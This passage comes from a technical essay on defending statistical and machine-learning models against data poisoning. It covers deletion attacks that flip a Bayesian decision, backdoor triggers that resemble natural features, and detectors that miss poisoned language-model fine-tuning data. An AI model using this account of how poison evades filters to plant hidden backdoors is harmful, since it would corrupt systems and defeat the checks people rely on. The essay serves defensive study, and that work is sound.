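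The other example adds detail to the case of the regulator and the developer from the section on forecasting attacks. The data are radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, and the decision concerns a new home in Lake County. Remediation costs 2,000. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator should order remediation. Deleting seven homes from the data lowers the expected cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision.

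None of the seven homes is in Lake County. The model pools information between counties to improve estimates for those with few measurements, so deletions in five other counties can change the forecast for Lake County. A regulator who checked only the local records would find them complete. The example depends on a close decision, which is why Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County. If the expected health cost had been 5,000, seven deletions would probably not have been enough.

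Carreau and colleagues had already reversed a finding from a much larger dataset, a trial of small business loans with 16,560 firms in Mexico. The estimated effect on profits was −4.71, with an interval that just included zero. Deleting or duplicating a total of 20 records, 0.12 percent of the data, changed the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A defender could look for duplicates, but clean datasets contain them too, and the attack can also work by deletion alone, which Carreau and colleagues consider far harder to detect.

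Some of their other attacks were selective. In data on 404 Boston homes, 30 deletions and duplications cut the estimated effect of an extra room on price from 3.2 to 0.8 but barely changed the estimated effect of a house's age. A defender who checks whether familiar results still hold could therefore miss the tampering.

### How few removals would change the conclusion?

A defender can't inspect missing records but can test how easily a few deletions would change the result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a method for this in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They had non-malicious causes of missing data in mind, such as people whom surveyors fail to reach or who refuse to answer. They found that some results in high-profile economics studies reverse when an analyst drops less than 1 percent of the sample.

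*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the test to genetics, explains the calculation:

1. Choose the number that decides the conclusion, such as an estimated effect whose sign matters.
2. Work out each record's influence, meaning the rate at which that number changes as the record's weight falls.
3. Sort the records by influence, and add up the influences from the top until the predicted total is enough to change the conclusion.
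4. Report how many records that took, as a share of the sample.

The defender can then delete those records and repeat the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, the defender has proof that deleting so few records is enough to change it. If it doesn't, deleting another set of the same size might still change it, because adding up influences only approximates the effect of deleting a set. The approximation is most accurate for small sets.

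A small standard error offers little protection against the deletion of records. Suppose an effect is 0.02 standard deviations and the analyst has 100,000 normally distributed observations. The standard error is about 0.003, so the effect is more than six standard errors from zero, and almost any analyst would call it real. Deleting the largest 1 percent of the values lowers the mean by about 0.027 and makes the effect negative. With ten million observations, the standard error would be ten times smaller, but deleting 1 percent would still lower the mean by 0.027. An effect that is large compared with the spread of individual records protects a conclusion from deletion.

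The quick ranking can make a conclusion look safer than it is. Naveiro and colleagues note that the simplest version of their attack is essentially the same calculation, done once on the original data. On the soil samples, that version didn't bring the flooding effect down to zero even with 40 deletions, while the better methods came close to zero with 20 by recalculating the influences as the posterior changed. A defender who fears a capable attacker should therefore run the slower attack on their own data. Both papers on posterior attacks suggest using the attacks this way to measure how robust an analysis is.

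This kind of audit measures how fragile a decision is and can't show that anyone has deleted data. The Lake County decision was fragile before the attack and probably more fragile afterwards, since seven deletions had moved the difference between the two costs by 212, or about 30 per home, and left it only 24 below zero. An auditor might find that removing one more home, this time one with a low reading, would switch the decision back. That would be a useful warning, but the auditor would need other evidence to know which decision the complete data supported. An attacker who could delete more homes would leave a larger margin, and the poisoned result would then pass the audit.

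### Hidden triggers and natural features

A backdoor attack adds or alters records, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender can't find those records without further assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

Their main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the correct labels unchanged. Adding a hat to any picture then made a model trained on these images more likely to classify that picture as a cat. But an honest collection might also contain many cats in hats, and a model trained on it would learn the same association. A detector that sees only the images and labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or flags honest data as poisoned.

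Some triggers arise without poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

Two explanations can fit the same data without being equally probable, so a Bayesian defender can treat a dataset full of cats in hats as evidence of tampering if such images are rare in untampered photographs. This requires an assumption about how common those images are, which is the sort of further assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs. Their claim rests on examples and on the lack of any good statistical description of natural images, and it doesn't rule out detection where such a description exists.

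Existing defences differ in what they assume. Some assume that poisoned images form a separate group inside the neural network, which an adaptive attacker can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small or simple, but an attacker can use a hat, which is neither. Others assume that the poison makes the model worse on clean images, which an attacker can avoid by leaving the labels correct. Certified defences assume that the model needs only features that appear in more images than the attacker can poison. In practice, models also need rarer features, so these certificates cover only small amounts of poison.

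Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with the feature improves the model's answers on examples that have it. A backdoor has to be strong in this sense to work. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to remove the weaker, planted one first.

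To measure the strength of features, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for each of eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5 and 10 percent of the images. They then removed the 10 percent of images most associated with strong features, or 20 percent in one case with more poison. This defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11 and 76 percent to between 83 and 85 percent, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

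The assumption failed at first in one of the eight cases, which had a large amount of poison. A random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30 percent instead of 50 percent solved the problem. But the researchers could see that the method was failing because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know this and would need another reason to change the subset size. Khaddaj and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about the method and used a weaker trigger.

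### Replies and later tests

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) observes that detection is clearly impossible if the clean and backdoored data have the same distribution, and has to exclude that case to define the problem properly. It also gives the detector outside information by allowing it to collect extra clean samples that the attacker can't see.

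Experiments also support this. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning data, cites a test of five criteria for picking out clean images in CIFAR-10. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

The results for text are also poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones in a set of mathematics problems for training a language model. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge then looked for the poison, with the share of examples to flag set to the true poisoning rate. Most configurations found none of it. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which included defenders who knew the attack's exact method and target, reports that poisoning can survive defences that filter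 or change the data.

Filters have done much better on spoken commands. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that usually removed over 98 percent of the poison and never removed more than 8 percent of the clean recordings. The triggers were sounds such as a clap, a whistle or a bark. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, because the defender benefits from knowing that such sounds are rare in clean recordings of single words.

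Even removing 99 percent of the poisoned data may not be enough. In one set of tests, doing so left 54 poisoned recordings, and according to the same work, a few dozen can make the attack much more successful.

### What a small trusted sample can settle

A few records of known quality can sometimes distinguish between two explanations when the received data can't. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this problem and allows most of the data to be bad. Suppose 30 percent of the records are genuine and follow N(0,1), and the attacker has created two fake groups of 35 percent each, with the same shape but centred at −5 and 5. No procedure can tell from these data alone which group is real, but one can return a list of three candidate means, one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

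In the semi-verified version, the defender also has a few records known to come from the clean source. In the example, a single verified record lies closest to the correct centre about 99 percent of the time. The defender uses the large untrusted dataset to find accurate candidates and the small trusted one to choose between them.

The method is less helpful against stealthy poison, because the candidates are then close together. To detect a shift of 0.14, the unavoidable error with 10 percent poison, the defender needs about 200 verified records, enough for a 95 percent interval of ±0.14. Those records alone would already give a usable estimate of the mean. With 10,000 features they would not, because their average would typically be a distance of about 7 from the true mean. Choosing from a short list still takes far fewer records than estimating the mean from scratch.

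However, the chosen estimate can be only as accurate as the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, which also limited what a trusted sample could achieve, and aims to find more accurate ones. How best to combine a small trusted sample with a large untrusted one is still an open question.

Practical defences differ widely in how much trusted data they need. *SAGE* lists some that use 100 examples, several that use 1,000, and De-Pois, which by default uses a fifth of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. With only 0.5 percent of the training data, De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7. *SCR* (2026) describes a detector that needs a small set of clean, labelled images but no information about the attack's type or target, the amount of poison, or whether there is any.

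A small trusted sample will miss some features of clean data. A feature found in one of every 1,000 genuine images has about a 90 percent chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and about a 37 percent chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. A defender who treats every feature missing from the sample as a trigger will therefore discard many rare but genuine images. Checking whether the feature is tied to one label helps, but some genuine features, such as tennis balls, are also tied to one label.

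Confirmed examples of poison are also useful. *SAGE* points out that investigations after an attack identify both good and bad records, but existing defences use only the good ones. Knowledge that isn't in the form of records can help too. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes systems that check a model's answers against a database of established medical facts, which can expose a poisoned model even if every training record looked normal.

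### Records of where data came from

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies to a detector that sees only the images and labels, not to a defender who also knows who supplied them. If 500 pictures of cats in hats came from 400 unconnected people, they probably reflect a fashion for dressing up cats. If the same pictures all came from one account opened last week, the defender has a good reason to set them aside. An attacker can respond by spreading the poison over many accounts, but that takes more effort.

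Such records are even more useful against deletion. If the surveyors on the Meuse had deposited a numbered list of their 152 samples with someone else before the analysis, the regulator could have seen, without any statistics, that 20 were missing. A total count would be weaker protection, since an attacker could delete ten samples and duplicate ten others. The list must also be stored where the attacker can't edit it to match the altered data.

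A complete list shows only that nobody has changed the data since the list was made. It doesn't show whether the original measurements were taken honestly or whether some samples were never collected. If a developer persuaded seven homeowners not to test for radon, the effect on the Lake County decision would be the same as if the developer had deleted their results, but every file would still match the list. To notice the missing tests, the regulator would need a sampling plan, drawn up in advance, that names the homes to be tested.

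## Do beliefs about the attacker's goals improve the defence?

A defender who knows where the data came from often has some idea what each supplier wants. Worst-case methods ignore these beliefs, while adversarial risk analysis (ARA) bases the defence on them. Using them can lower the average loss, but the attacker can also exploit them.

### A seller and a rival

A shopping website estimates a product's quality, θ, from a very large number of ratings. Honest ratings follow N(θ,1), but an attacker has planted 10 percent of the ratings. The attacker is either the seller, who wants a high estimate, or a rival, who wants a low one. The website's staff put the probability that it was the seller at 0.8.

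Either attacker can shift the median by 0.14, the smallest worst-case bias that any estimator can achieve with 10 percent poison. Each can also place the poison so that both cases produce identical data. The staff can see that something is wrong, because the ratings have a variance of about 1.12 instead of 1, but they can't tell whether the true quality is 0.14 above or below the median.

If the staff report the median, the squared bias is 0.0195 in both cases. But the expected bias is 0.8 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.084, so they could subtract 0.084 from the median. The remaining bias is then 0.056 if the seller planted the ratings and −0.224 if the rival did. The mean squared bias falls to

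0.8 × 0.056² + 0.2 × 0.224² = 0.0125

which is 36 percent lower than before. The worst case, however, rises from 0.0195 to 0.050.

The correction also needs a roughly accurate probability. If the true probability that the seller did it is below 0.65, subtracting 0.084 from the median gives a larger mean squared bias than leaving it alone. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs.

| Believed probability of the seller | Amount subtracted | Mean squared bias if the belief is right | Worst case | True probability needed for the correction to help |
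|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.028 | 0.0187 | 0.0281 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.084 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.126 | 0.0037 | 0.0705 | 0.725 |

### The least favourable prior

In the first row, a Bayesian who considers the two attackers equally likely reports the plain median, as a minimax defender would. This agreement follows from a general result in the decision theory Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The least favourable prior is the one for which a Bayesian's best procedure has the highest average loss. Under standard conditions, a minimax procedure is the Bayes procedure for that prior. Huber's estimator follows the same pattern, with a worst-case distribution in place of the prior.

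A minimax defender therefore acts like a Bayesian with the least favourable prior, meaning the least helpful beliefs possible. Other beliefs can improve on this only if they are more informative and close enough to the truth.

A defender with only a vague suspicion about the attacker's goals does better to ignore it, unless the worst case hardly matters. Suppose the staff assign a probability of 0.55 to the seller being responsible. Acting on this belief lowers the mean squared bias by only 1 percent if that probability is correct, but raises the worst case by 21 percent. The reduction grows with the square of the probability's distance from 0.5, while the rise in the worst case is roughly proportional to that distance when the distance is small.

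### Limiting the damage from a wrong belief

A defender can use a prior without trusting it completely. Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a way to do this in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. The analyst first decides how far the worst-case loss may exceed the minimax value, then picks the procedure within that limit that has the lowest average loss under a prior guessed from experience.

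The next table applies this to the website, whose staff still believe that the seller is responsible with probability 0.8.

| Permitted rise in the worst case | Amount subtracted | Mean squared bias if the belief is right | Worst case | True probability needed for the correction to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | – |
| 25% | 0.016 | 0.0170 | 0.0244 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.0152 | 0.0293 | 0.56 |
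| 100% | 0.058 | 0.0132 | 0.0390 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.084 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.65 |

If the staff let the worst case double, they get about 90 percent of the possible saving. Getting the last 10 percent raises the worst case by more than another quarter. With a limit of 25 percent, the staff subtract the amount that would suit a belief of about 0.56, so the limit has the same effect as lowering their confidence.

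To apply the compromise exactly, the defender has to know the minimax loss, which depends on ε and is usually unknown for a trained classifier. The defender could instead use an upper bound, such as the certificates that Steinhardt and colleagues compute for outlier filters. The defender would rule out every filter whose certified loss is too high, then choose the remaining filter that does best against the forecast attacks.

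### When bad data take a known form

The seller and the rival could produce identical data because they were free to write any rating. Restricting what they can write can let the defender estimate the mean more accurately. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) contrast Huber's model, where an arbitrary Q leaves an error of order ε at any sample size, with a more restricted model, where the error can shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

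In the mean-shift model, a bad record has the same random noise as a clean one, but the attacker shifts its centre, by an amount that can differ from record to record. A seller who can't write ratings but can bribe real customers to raise their honest scores would produce data of roughly this kind, as would someone who adds an offset to a sensor's readings.

This restriction rules out the hiding trick. To make the two cases look the same, the poison's distribution has to start abruptly at the median, which gives it a sharp corner. A mixture of shifted normal distributions is always smooth, so it cannot have that shape. The two cases therefore produce different data, although the difference may be tiny.

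Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, worked out how much a defender can gain from this for normal data. Their estimator uses the characteristic function, which describes how strongly the data vary at each frequency ω. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies this function by exp(−ω²/2). They divide out that factor and look for the one location that must account for at least a share 1 − ε of what remains.

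If the share of bad records is between 1/√n and one quarter, the best achievable error is of order

ε / √log(eε²n)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With 10 percent bad data, and ignoring constants, this is smaller than the error in Huber's model by a factor of about 2.4 with 10,000 records and 3.2 with a million. Halving the error that 10,000 records allow would take about 200 billion records. The error does vanish eventually, but for normal data a defender would rarely collect enough records to notice.

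Knowing the direction of the shift helps much more. Kotekal and Gao compare their result with earlier work on a version in which every shift is positive, as it would be if only the seller could be cheating. In that version, the logarithm in the formula for the squared error is raised to the third power instead of the first. With a million records and 10 percent bad data, the error falls by a factor of about 28, again ignoring constants. Estimation also remains possible when most of the records are bad, whereas with shifts in both directions no method works once nearly half are bad. Here, combining a belief about the attacker's goal with one about the attacker's methods helps far more than either belief alone.

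The gain also depends on the shape of the clean data. Suppose 10 percent of the data is bad and the defender wants an error of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bounds from Diakonikolas and colleagues imply that about a million records are enough if the clean noise follows a Laplace distribution, and about 100 if it is uniform over an interval. Sharp features, such as the ends of an interval, survive shifting and make the true centre easier to find. For a few very smooth distributions, no amount of data brings the error to zero. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives a fast algorithm that works with many features, so computation isn't the main obstacle, at least for normal data.

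All these gains disappear if the attacker can write exact values, and the estimator might then do worse than the median. At ω = 3, removing the noise means multiplying the characteristic function by about 90. If the poison contains no noise, this step cancels nothing and magnifies the poison about 90 times. A defender should therefore rely on the mean-shift model only when something outside the data enforces it, such as a device that the attacker can disturb but not replace.

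### Attackers who act where the forecast is weak

The strongest objection to attacker models is that a poisoner who learns the defender's prior can choose an attack that has low probability under it. Unlike accidental errors, an adaptive attacker responds to the defender's beliefs, so a prior that was accurate when the defender chose it may become wrong because the defender used it.

The website shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 percent of products have a seller who is willing to cheat, and the other 20 percent have a rival who is. Planting ratings is worthwhile only if it moves the published estimate by at least 0.1, and without a correction either attacker could move it by 0.14. The staff announce that they will subtract 0.084 from the median whenever the ratings look contaminated. A seller can now raise the estimate by only 0.056 and gives up, but a rival can lower it by 0.224. All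 the remaining planted ratings come from rivals, so every correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

An attacker may also be able to manipulate the evidence behind the forecast, so records of past attacks need the same protection as the training data. If the staff base their 80 percent on 100 past attacks, of which 80 pushed ratings up, a rival can stage 100 more upward attacks that are clumsy enough to be caught. The record then shows 180 upward attacks out of 200, so the staff raise their forecast to 90 percent and the correction to 0.11. The rival's real attack then lowers the estimate by 0.25.

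A minimax defender avoids both problems by simply using the median. This gives neither attacker an advantage over the other, and the worst case doesn't depend on who attacks or what they have learned about the defence.

### The reply from adversarial risk analysis

An ARA analyst would answer that the staff were wrong to treat the attackers' behaviour as fixed. The probability of an attack should depend on the defence, as it did in the forecast of planted reports. In the example, the correction of 0.084 still lowers the mean squared bias over all products from 0.0195 to 0.010, because most products are no longer attacked. Staff who foresee this change in behaviour can do better with a correction of just over 0.04, which is enough to discourage the sellers, helps the rivals less, and lowers the mean squared bias to about 0.0065.

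This strategy works only if the staff commit to it. Once sellers have given up, contaminated ratings are a sign that a rival is at work, so the staff will be tempted to add to the median instead of subtracting from it. If sellers expect them to add, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The forecast therefore has to include what attackers expect the staff to do. This is the regress that analysts using ARA stop by judging how far the attacker reasons.

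The plan also depends on the assumed threshold of 0.1, but isn't very sensitive to it. If sellers are willing to cheat for a gain of 0.09, a correction of 0.04 doesn't deter them. The mean squared bias is then about 0.0144, more than twice the forecast but still lower than with no correction.

ARA analysts also recommend priors wide enough to reflect the defender's ignorance, but the protection these give depends on how the defender widens them. Suppose the staff think the seller's probability is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. The average is still 0.8, so they still subtract 0.084, and the extra uncertainty gives them no protection. If they instead use the lowest value they consider plausible, 0.6, they subtract 0.028. The mean squared bias then falls by 20 percent if the true probability is 0.8, and by 4 percent if it is 0.6. Widening a prior can also mean adding attackers that the defender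 had left out, such as someone who deletes ratings.

The other part of the reply is that a defence can be too pessimistic if it always prepares for the worst. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, argue that minimax strategies can have this problem because attacker and defender rarely have exactly opposite goals. For example, an email provider wants to avoid blocking legitimate mail, while someone who sends phishing emails wants to profit from stolen card details. The phisher gains nothing from making the provider block more legitimate mail, so a defence against that outcome protects against an attack the phisher has no reason to make.

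Minimax defenders also rely on a belief about the attacker, because they assume a cap on ε, the share of bad ratings. Their guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who exceeds the cap, just as a forecast gives little against one whose goals it left out. If the real share is 20 percent instead of 10, a one-sided attacker can move the median by 0.32, which gives a squared bias of about 0.10. That is five times the worst case under the 10 percent cap and twice the loss from assuming the wrong attacker in the original example.

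Still, beliefs about how much data an attacker can submit deserve more trust than beliefs about the attacker's goals. A defender can often enforce a cap on submissions, for instance by limiting how many ratings each account may submit, but can't control what attackers want. Guarantees are therefore better based on access controls, and beliefs about goals are better used to choose among defences whose worst case is already tolerable.

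### Bayesian games for regression

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) directly compares the competing strategies for a learner who fits a regression model without knowing exactly what the adversary wants. The learner uses a prior to express what it does know about those goals.

The adversary has a target prediction for each record and pays a cost for changing its inputs. In the version that Guo and colleagues present, the adversary's cost for one record is

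c × (prediction − target)² + (size of the change)²

where the weight c says how much the adversary cares about that record. Only the adversary knows c. If a model's prediction is simply the value of one input, which is 1, and the adversary's target is 0, the best altered input is 1/(1 + c). An adversary with c = 1 lowers it to 0.5, and one with c = 9 lowers it to 0.1. The learner averages over such responses using a prior on c, and chooses the model with the lowest expected cost. The solution is a Bayesian equilibrium of the kind Harsanyi proposed.

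Großhans and colleagues identify conditions under which there is exactly one such equilibrium. They then compare its performance with that of a Nash equilibrium strategy for known goals, a minimax strategy, and ordinary linear regression. This is almost the comparison a defender against poisoning needs.

However, the adversary in these games attacks at test time. Großhans and colleagues write that the adversary has some control over how the data arise, which could also describe poisoning. But Guo and colleagues define the game formally as one where the learner trains on data from one distribution and the adversary changes the distribution of the new cases the finished model will meet. The altered training table in their equations is used only to estimate those future changes.

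The learner in these games therefore has a clean sample, which a defender against poisoning may lack. Success in a test-time game would not show that the Bayesian equilibrium can handle poisoned training data.

These games have also had limited use because they are hard to compute. Guo and colleagues note that earlier conditions for a unique equilibrium covered only squared-error costs, and that earlier algorithms weren't guaranteed to find it. They extend the theory to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic loss common in spam filtering, and give algorithms that are guaranteed to converge in two special cases. The theory generally doesn't cover neural networks because their costs aren't convex.

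### What the test-time experiments can show

Arce and colleagues compared defences based on a distribution over attacks with a version of worst-case training. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and attacked them with small changes to the images. A one-step attack changes the image once, in the direction that most increases the model's loss, while a 50-step attack refines the change repeatedly. The table shows the share of digits each network classified correctly at one attack strength.

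| Defence | Clean images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| Training on one-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Training on a mixture of attack types | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Inferring the original image | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Every defence that used a distribution over attacks did better under attack than the fixed one-step training in the second row. The results for regression were similar. On a dataset of wine ratings, the 50-step attack raised the typical prediction error to 6.46 for the fixed version but only to 1.09 for the mixture, although their errors on clean data were almost the same.

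These results are weaker evidence that beliefs about goals help than they appear. The second and third rows differ mainly in the random noise that Arce and colleagues added to the attacked images. This noise doesn't represent beliefs about what an attacker wants, so the improvement may come from more varied training examples. In addition, the fixed version trained on one-step attacks, which approximate the worst case poorly. Researchers who aim for worst-case robustness usually train on multi-step attacks, and a defence trained that way would have been harder to beat.

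The methods also differ in accuracy on clean images, which makes them hard to rank. Inferring the original image gave the best result against the 50-step attack, but it was 8 percentage points less accurate than the mixture on clean images. It is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 42 percent of the images.

Rios Insua and colleagues tested ACRA, their model of a spammer who adds innocent words. Under attack, ACRA classified 92 percent of emails correctly, compared with 76 percent for the undefended filter. It also beat the undefended filter's 89 percent on unaltered mail. They suggest that allowing for an adversary may discourage a model from fitting accidental patterns. But they didn't include a minimax defence, so the test shows that forecasting the attacker's behaviour is better than no defence, but not whether it is better than worst-case protection.

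### A direct test on poisoned training data

None of these experiments poisons the training data. A direct test would run a forecast-based defence and a worst-case defence on the same poisoned data and compare the resulting models.

The two defences should belong to the same family, such as TRIM or variance filters, so that only the use of beliefs differs. The worst-case version's settings would minimise the largest loss over all attacks up to a cap. The forecast-based version's settings would minimise the average loss over simulated attackers. Neither version would have to infer which attack produced the data. Both would have the same cap, trusted records and computing budget.

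The two defences must also lose the same amount of accuracy on clean data. A strict filter can do well under attack because it discards more records, and the harm from discarding them shows only when nobody attacks. The experimenters could tune both defences until each raises the clean test error by 1 percent, and only then introduce poison.

The experimenters should fix the prior before anyone designs the attacks, and people who know the application but not the defences should write it. Each defence would then face three sets of attacks:

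1. Attacks by simulated poisoners whose goals and beliefs come from the prior.
2. Attacks with goals or methods that the prior leaves out, such as pushing a prediction the other way, or deleting records when the prior expects additions.
3. Attacks that an adaptive poisoner designs against each defence separately, knowing its settings and the prior, with equal effort spent on both.

The first set measures how much accurate beliefs help the defence. The second measures how much accidental errors in those beliefs harm it, and the third measures the harm from errors that an attacker caused deliberately. A result from the first set alone would prove little, because a Bayes procedure by definition has the lowest average loss under its own prior, apart from errors in computing it.

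Testing two more defences would make the results easier to interpret. One would choose its settings using equally varied attacks with randomly assigned goals. If it did as well as the forecast-based defence, the variety of the attacks would explain the gain, as it may in Arce and colleagues' experiments. The other would be a Hodges–Lehmann compromise, which uses the forecast but limits how much the worst-case loss can rise.

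In the example of the seller and the rival, the full correction has a mean squared bias of 0.0125 when attacks follow the prior and 0.050 when an adaptive rival exploits it, compared with 0.0195 for the median in both cases. The full correction is therefore worth using only if more than about 81 percent of attacks follow the prior. If the correction is limited so that the worst case rises by no more than 25 percent, this threshold falls to about 66 percent. The proposed test would provide similar break-even figures for real models and datasets, which a defender could compare with the record of past attacks.
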